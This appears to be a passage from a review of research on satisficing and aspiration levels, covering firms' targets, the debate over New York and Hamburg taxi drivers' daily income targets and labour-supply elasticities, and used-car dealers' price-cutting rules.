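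Saving effort is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because other people's presence makes a difference. In the replication, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025, *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*) found that 56 per cent of people kept to the original restaurant when they were alone, compared with 92 per cent when another person was playing on the same grid and 88 per cent when they wrongly believed that a computer player was a person. Some may have been keeping out of the other player's way, since people usually chose a different restaurant from the other player, although they had been told that this did not matter. But people also persisted more when someone was just sitting in the room reading a book, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that people value being predictable to others.

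## Evidence from firms and working lives

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers decided what counted as success. People at work pursue their own purposes or ones set by an employer, usually without a formula for combining them. Evidence from work is therefore more realistic but harder to interpret, because an observer has to work out what people want as well as how they choose.

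### A decision inside one company

Cyert, Simon and Trow (1956), in *Observation of a Business Decision*, studied a company that was considering whether to use electronic data-processing equipment, which was then new. They thought the usual economic account left out much of what managers do. Managers have to notice that there is a problem worth solving, look for options, and find out what would follow from each.

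Cyert and his co-authors add that managers seldom compare options by profit alone, partly because some important consequences are hard to express in money. They usually look for a satisfactory option, one that reaches a stated goal and meets several "auxiliary conditions". For example, a manager choosing a data-processing system might want quicker accounts but reject any system that costs too much or that the staff could not learn to run.

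This describes constrained satisficing, but one company is little evidence of what managers usually do. Simon had also published his theory the year before, so the observers knew what they were looking for. A stricter test would be whether managers stop looking once they find a system that meets every condition, even when they could easily examine another.

### Firms with several targets

Later researchers used the records of many firms. *Structuring the situation* (2023) reviews this work and puts the number of studies at well over 200. Most compare a firm's profitability with an aspiration level estimated from its past results and those of similar firms. Firms that fall short tend to change something, for instance by spending more on research, launching products or forming alliances. This fits Cyert and March's theory that managers look for a remedy when a result is not good enough. But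 a study of one goal can't show how managers deal with several. Hu (2012) notes in *A Behavioral Perspective on Attention Allocation Among Multiple Goals* that earlier studies of how firms divide their attention had covered two goals at most.

Greve (2008), in *A behavioral theory of firm growth*, studied how Norwegian insurance companies pursued two goals, profitability and size. He proposed that managers judge whether their firm is big enough by comparing it with others. If they attend to profit first and size afterwards, a firm that is smaller than its rivals should try to grow mainly when its profits are satisfactory. The insurers' growth followed this pattern.

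A manager who weighed profit against size could produce the same pattern. If extra profit matters less to her once profits are high, she will care relatively more about size in good years. Profitable firms also have more money to expand with. To rule out these explanations, a researcher would need to find a sudden change in growth at the profit level that managers regard as good enough.

Some studies link a particular goal to a particular response. According to *Structuring the situation*, firms whose market share is too low change their position in the market, and firms that have accidents improve their safety. The review concludes that firms do seem to treat goals separately. This evidence is simple, however, because almost any sensible manager would improve safety after an accident. Even a manager who weighs safety against profit has a reason to spend more on safety if she learns from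 an accident that the risk was higher than she thought.

Firms also pursue targets that outsiders reward. *Strategic Upward Striving Toward $100 Million Revenue* reports that firms' revenue grows faster as it approaches $100 million a year. Firms that reach this figure suddenly get more coverage from analysts and the media, more investment from new institutions and higher pay for their executives. The round number therefore works like the pass marks in the laboratory tasks, and a manager who wanted only money and attention would also push for faster growth just before reaching it. The study found no fall in profitability, so these firms do not seem to have sacrificed profitability for revenue growth.

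The evidence on where firms' own targets come from is better. *On the Significance of Information* (Jacobs, 2021) describes an experiment in which Theresa Lant had teams of business students and managers run simulated companies and set their own sales goals. The teams' goals fit a pattern of adjusting to past results better than they fit the forecasts of a fully rational planner. A study of news magazines found that publishers mostly compared themselves with their own past performance, but looked at competitors when they were close to bankruptcy. These findings support the general idea behind Cyert and March's formula for aspiration levels, but they also suggest that the formula's weights change with a firm's circumstances, which makes the firm's next target harder to predict.

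### Whether a firm chooses like a person

A firm can deal with its goals one at a time even if nobody in it does. For example, one manager may be responsible for safety and another for sales. The first acts after an accident and the second after a bad quarter, so the firm appears to an outsider to treat the two goals separately. But each manager may weigh many considerations against each other in her own decisions.

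A firm's minimum levels may also be a compromise between people. Suppose the sales manager wants large stocks so she can fill every order, and the finance manager wants small ones because they tie up money. They agree on a minimum of four weeks' stock. Neither thinks four weeks is the right amount, so the figure reflects their bargaining more than what either regards as good enough.

*Intraorganizational Decision Processes Influencing the EDP Staff Budget*, a field study of a data-processing department, describes two managers who were directly responsible for proposing the department's salary budget but whose proposals were influenced by other managers' decisions. When one manager's decision limits what another can propose, the limit may be a purpose for the first and an outside limit for the second.

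Employees also differ from people pursuing their own goals in that they may not care about the goals they are given, so firms motivate them with pay and promotion. A manager who acts only when a figure falls below target may be satisficing, or she may know that her superiors will question her about it at the next review. According to *Structuring the situation*, there is little evidence that individual employees satisfice on goals they are given. The large literature on firms is therefore good evidence about how organisations react to poor results, but weak evidence about how one person combines several purposes.

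New businesses are a closer comparison, because their founders make many of the decisions. Wennberg, Delmar and McKelvie (2017), in *Variable Risk Preferences in New Venture Growth and Survival*, followed 14,760 new ventures in professional services. They assumed that founders pay attention to a survival level and a higher level they aspire to, and found that founders' willingness to take risks changed as their ventures aged. This fits Ellis's account of attention, although founders also learn more about their business over time.

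### Taxi drivers and the daily income target

Taxi drivers are useful to study because many choose when to go home. They want both income and free time, and nobody tells them how to weigh one against the other. Their hourly earnings also vary, so researchers can see how drivers respond when income becomes easier to get.

Colin Camerer, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Richard Thaler (1997) suggested that New York taxi drivers work until they reach an income target for the day. A driver with a target of $200 works ten hours when she earns $20 an hour, but only eight when she earns $25. She treats the target as a requirement and maximises her free time subject to meeting it, which is constrained optimisation. A driver who weighed income against free time would probably work longer on days when she earns more per hour, because one good day hardly changes how rich she is.

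Working to a target costs the driver money. Suppose she earns $20 an hour on Monday and $30 an hour on Tuesday. With a target of $200 a day, she works ten hours on Monday and six hours and forty minutes on Tuesday, and earns $400 in total. If she worked the shorter shift on Monday and the longer one on Tuesday, she would earn about $433 for the same number of hours.

Economists measure the response by an elasticity, roughly the percentage change in hours worked when hourly earnings rise by 1 per cent. A driver who always stops at her target has an elasticity of −1, because her hours fall in proportion as her hourly earnings rise. A positive elasticity means drivers work longer on days when hourly earnings are higher. Camerer and his colleagues used three samples totalling fewer than 2,000 shifts. Their estimates included −0.319 and −0.975, so drivers worked about 3 and 9 per cent less respectively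 when hourly earnings were 10 per cent higher.

The economist Henry Farber disputed this. In 2005 he found that the hours drivers had worked predicted whether they stopped work after a trip more reliably than the money they had earned. In 2008 he found that drivers were more likely to stop once they reached an estimated target, but that the targets were too high or too unstable to explain much. In *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain*, he used the records of every New York taxi trip from 2009 to 2013 and concluded that drivers tend to work longer when they can earn more, whether or not they expected the increase. His main estimate of the elasticity of hours with respect to earnings was 0.589, though it was negative for just under a third of drivers.

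Vincent Crawford and Juanjuan Meng (2011) proposed a compromise, in which a driver has one target for income and another for hours. She can miss either target, but missing it lowers her overall score more than beating it raises the score. This model fitted some of Farber's earlier data better than a model without targets. Its targets resemble Simon's aspiration levels, but the driver still combines income and hours into one score, like the commuter who loses extra points for too little exercise.

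### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers count working hours. Buchholz, Shum and Xu (2025), in *Rethinking Reference Dependence*, show that New York drivers wait longer between passengers as their shifts go on. They think this is mainly because tired drivers take more breaks. A driver's average hourly earnings fall by about $2 over a shift of eight or nine hours, and this would happen even if no driver had an earnings target. An analyst who compares hours with average earnings may therefore conclude that low pay makes drivers work longer, when working longer has lowered their average pay.

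To see how much this matters, Buchholz and colleagues applied both earlier methods to New York records from 2012 and gradually removed long waits from the working hours. Of the two, Farber's method allows for more differences between days and compares each driver with herself.

| How they counted working hours | Elasticity, Camerer's method | Elasticity, Farber's method |
|---|---|---|
| Including all waiting time | −0.68 | 0.52 |
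| Leaving out waiting beyond 30 minutes | −0.37 | 0.97 |
| Leaving out waiting beyond 10 minutes | 0.05 | 1.51 |
| Using typical waits instead of actual ones | 0.42 | 1.87 |

Even the first row shows that the choice of method can reverse the result. The lower rows support the explanation based on breaks, but they probably overcorrect, because a driver may wait more than ten minutes on a slow day for lack of passengers. Leaving out these waits makes her shift look shorter on bad days, which raises the estimate whatever she does.

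The disagreement also concerns earnings late in a shift. Neil Thakral and Linh Tô reported in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points* (2021) that money a driver has just earned makes her more likely to stop, while money earned earlier in the shift has less effect. They explained this by an earnings target that changes during the day. A driver who does well in the morning comes to expect a higher total, so the morning's money no longer brings her closer to stopping, but an unexpectedly large fare in the evening does.

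Buchholz and colleagues explain this differently: a large fare often leaves the driver somewhere with few passengers. A trip to Newark airport paid about $53 an hour more than a trip within Manhattan, where drivers earned about $39 an hour. Afterwards, the driver earned about $25 an hour less than one who had stayed in Manhattan, so going home makes sense even without an income target. Earning 10 per cent more in the eighth hour raised a driver's chance of stopping by about 45 per cent of its usual value when the earnings came from trips to areas with few passengers, but lowered it by about 16 per cent when they came from trips to busy areas. A driver with an income target should have been more likely to stop in both cases.

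Buchholz and colleagues also built a model of drivers who have no target and weigh the money they expect from further work against the rising value of their time. They applied Camerer's method to shifts simulated from the model and got an elasticity of −0.60, even though the simulated drivers work longer when pay rises. A 10 per cent increase in one driver's earnings lengthens her average shift from 7.5 to 8.0 hours.

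This shows that negative estimates are poor evidence for income targets. The model can't rule out such targets, though, because it assumes that every dollar is worth the same to a driver, however much she has already earned. It also exaggerates the pattern it is meant to explain, since the same method gave an estimate of only −0.19 for the real shifts from those months.

### Evidence from other places

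*Taxi Drivers’ Response to Cancellations and No-Shows*, by Duong, Chu and Yao, avoids some of these problems by examining what drivers in Singapore did after passengers cancelled a booking or failed to appear. A driver who loses a fare this way has less money than she expected, but she does not end up in a distant suburb and learns little about what the next hour will pay. A driver who weighs income against free time has almost no reason to change her plans over one fare, whereas one with a daily income target has to work longer to reach it. The drivers' responses fitted an income target. This is the best recent evidence for such targets, because neither breaks nor distant trips can easily explain the responses.

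Experiments in which researchers changed people's pay mostly suggest that people don't work towards an earnings target. *Toward an Understanding of Reference-Dependent Labor Supply* (Andersen, Brandon and colleagues, 2014; published in a journal in 2026) reports an experiment with market vendors in India. The vendors worked more when they could earn more, and the researchers rejected the idea that they worked towards a target. In *Uber vs. Taxi*, Angrist, Caldwell and Hall used an experiment with Uber drivers in Boston to estimate a labour supply elasticity of about 1.2. But many Uber drivers have other jobs, so some of them may have moved hours from those jobs to Uber without giving up free time.

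Ernst Fehr and Lorenz Goette (2007) temporarily raised the pay of bicycle messengers, who chose to work more shifts but did slightly less work on each. Someone with a daily target who also wants to take advantage of a good month might behave like this, but so might someone who is tired from the extra shifts. Economists have still not settled the matter, and Adamo and Cantarella returned to it in *Count Your Losses, and Cut Your Blessings* (May 2026).

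### Simple rules for ending a shift

Most of these researchers assume that drivers maximise a combined score, and investigate whether it includes a target. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2021) asked in *How Do Taxi Drivers Terminate Their Shifts* whether drivers maximise such a score. To compare stopping now with driving on, a driver has to estimate what she will earn next. Farber had found that drivers could do this, because about 90 per cent of the variation in average hourly earnings in New York was predictable.

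Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs replied that individual drivers' earnings differ from the average. One taxi at the front of a station queue may get a passenger for the airport, while the next gets a passenger for a hotel round the corner. They analysed about 10 million trips by 3,261 drivers in Hamburg between 2013 and 2015. When they averaged earnings over at least 275 drivers in each hour, 12 per cent of the variation was unpredictable, much as Farber had found, but for individual drivers the figure was 96 per cent.

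They also tried to forecast what each driver would earn in the next hour. The average was €16.85, and guessing that every time gave a typical error of €13.87. Their best statistical model, which used the time, the weather, special events and the driver's shift so far, reduced the error only to €12.41. Using the driver's own past average did almost as well, with an error of €12.58.

They then compared six ways of predicting when a driver would stop. In two, the driver maximises a combined score for income and time, with or without targets like Crawford and Meng's. In the other four, she stops once she has earned a certain amount, worked a certain number of hours, reached a certain time of day or waited too long for a passenger. The researchers estimated each driver's threshold from some of her shifts and tested the rules on other shifts. A fixed income or a fixed number of hours best predicted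 when the great majority of drivers stopped. Maximising a combined score was the best predictor for fewer than 1 per cent.

The result depends partly on how the researchers derived predictions from the two maximising models. They assumed that a driver estimates the rest of her shift by averaging similar past shifts. If drivers form their expectations in another way, these models could predict poorly even when drivers do weigh income against time.

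An optimiser who could not predict her earnings would also work a fixed number of hours. Suppose a driver always expects to earn about €17 in the next hour, and the extra pay she would need to make up for her tiredness starts at zero and rises by €2 with each hour she works. She should stop after about eight and a half hours, whether she has earned €100 or €200. Employed drivers may also have to hand over the car at a certain time, although 784 drivers in the data owned their taxis and worked alone. Stopping at a fixed income is therefore much better evidence that drivers do not weigh earnings against tiredness than stopping after a fixed number of hours.

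Each of the four simple rules also has only one level, so none describes a driver who wants both to earn at least €150 and to be home by eight, which would be constrained satisficing. In their 2022 survey, Artinger and colleagues suggest that a driver sets a level for either income or hours, whichever matters more to her, and learns from experience which level balances the two reasonably well. If so, she weighs income against free time when she sets the level, not at the end of each trip.

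### Pricing used cars

In another case from the survey, an optimising model and a satisficing rule were each right about different things. A used-car dealer wants a high price and a quick sale, but can't know who will visit next week. Florian Artinger and Gerd Gigerenzer (2016) studied dealers who advertised online. Nearly all started with a high price, kept it for a fixed period, and then cut it repeatedly, usually by a set amount, until the car sold. Simon expected house sellers to lower their acceptance price in much the same way.

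The researchers compared this rule with a model by the economist Hal Varian, in which every seller sets prices so that none could profit by changing them. Varian's model matched the average price and the spread of prices across the market. It did not predict how a dealer changed the price of a particular car, but the simple rule did. Friedman's "as if" defence therefore works here for the market as a whole but not for a single dealer. The rule also explains why a dealer may ask different prices for two almost identical cars, since the cheaper one has been on sale for longer.

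The dealers set their levels to suit the local market. Where there were more people and more competing dealers, they waited less time before cutting the price. This makes sense because an unsold car in a busy area is probably too expensive, whereas in a quiet area the right buyer may not have seen it yet. Dealers may have learned a rule that comes close to maximising profit, as Lieder and Griffiths would expect. Each cut also gives up some money for a better chance of an early sale. To work out how much a dealer will pay to sell a week sooner, an observer would need to know how much each cut improves that chance, which the dealer may never have worked out herself.
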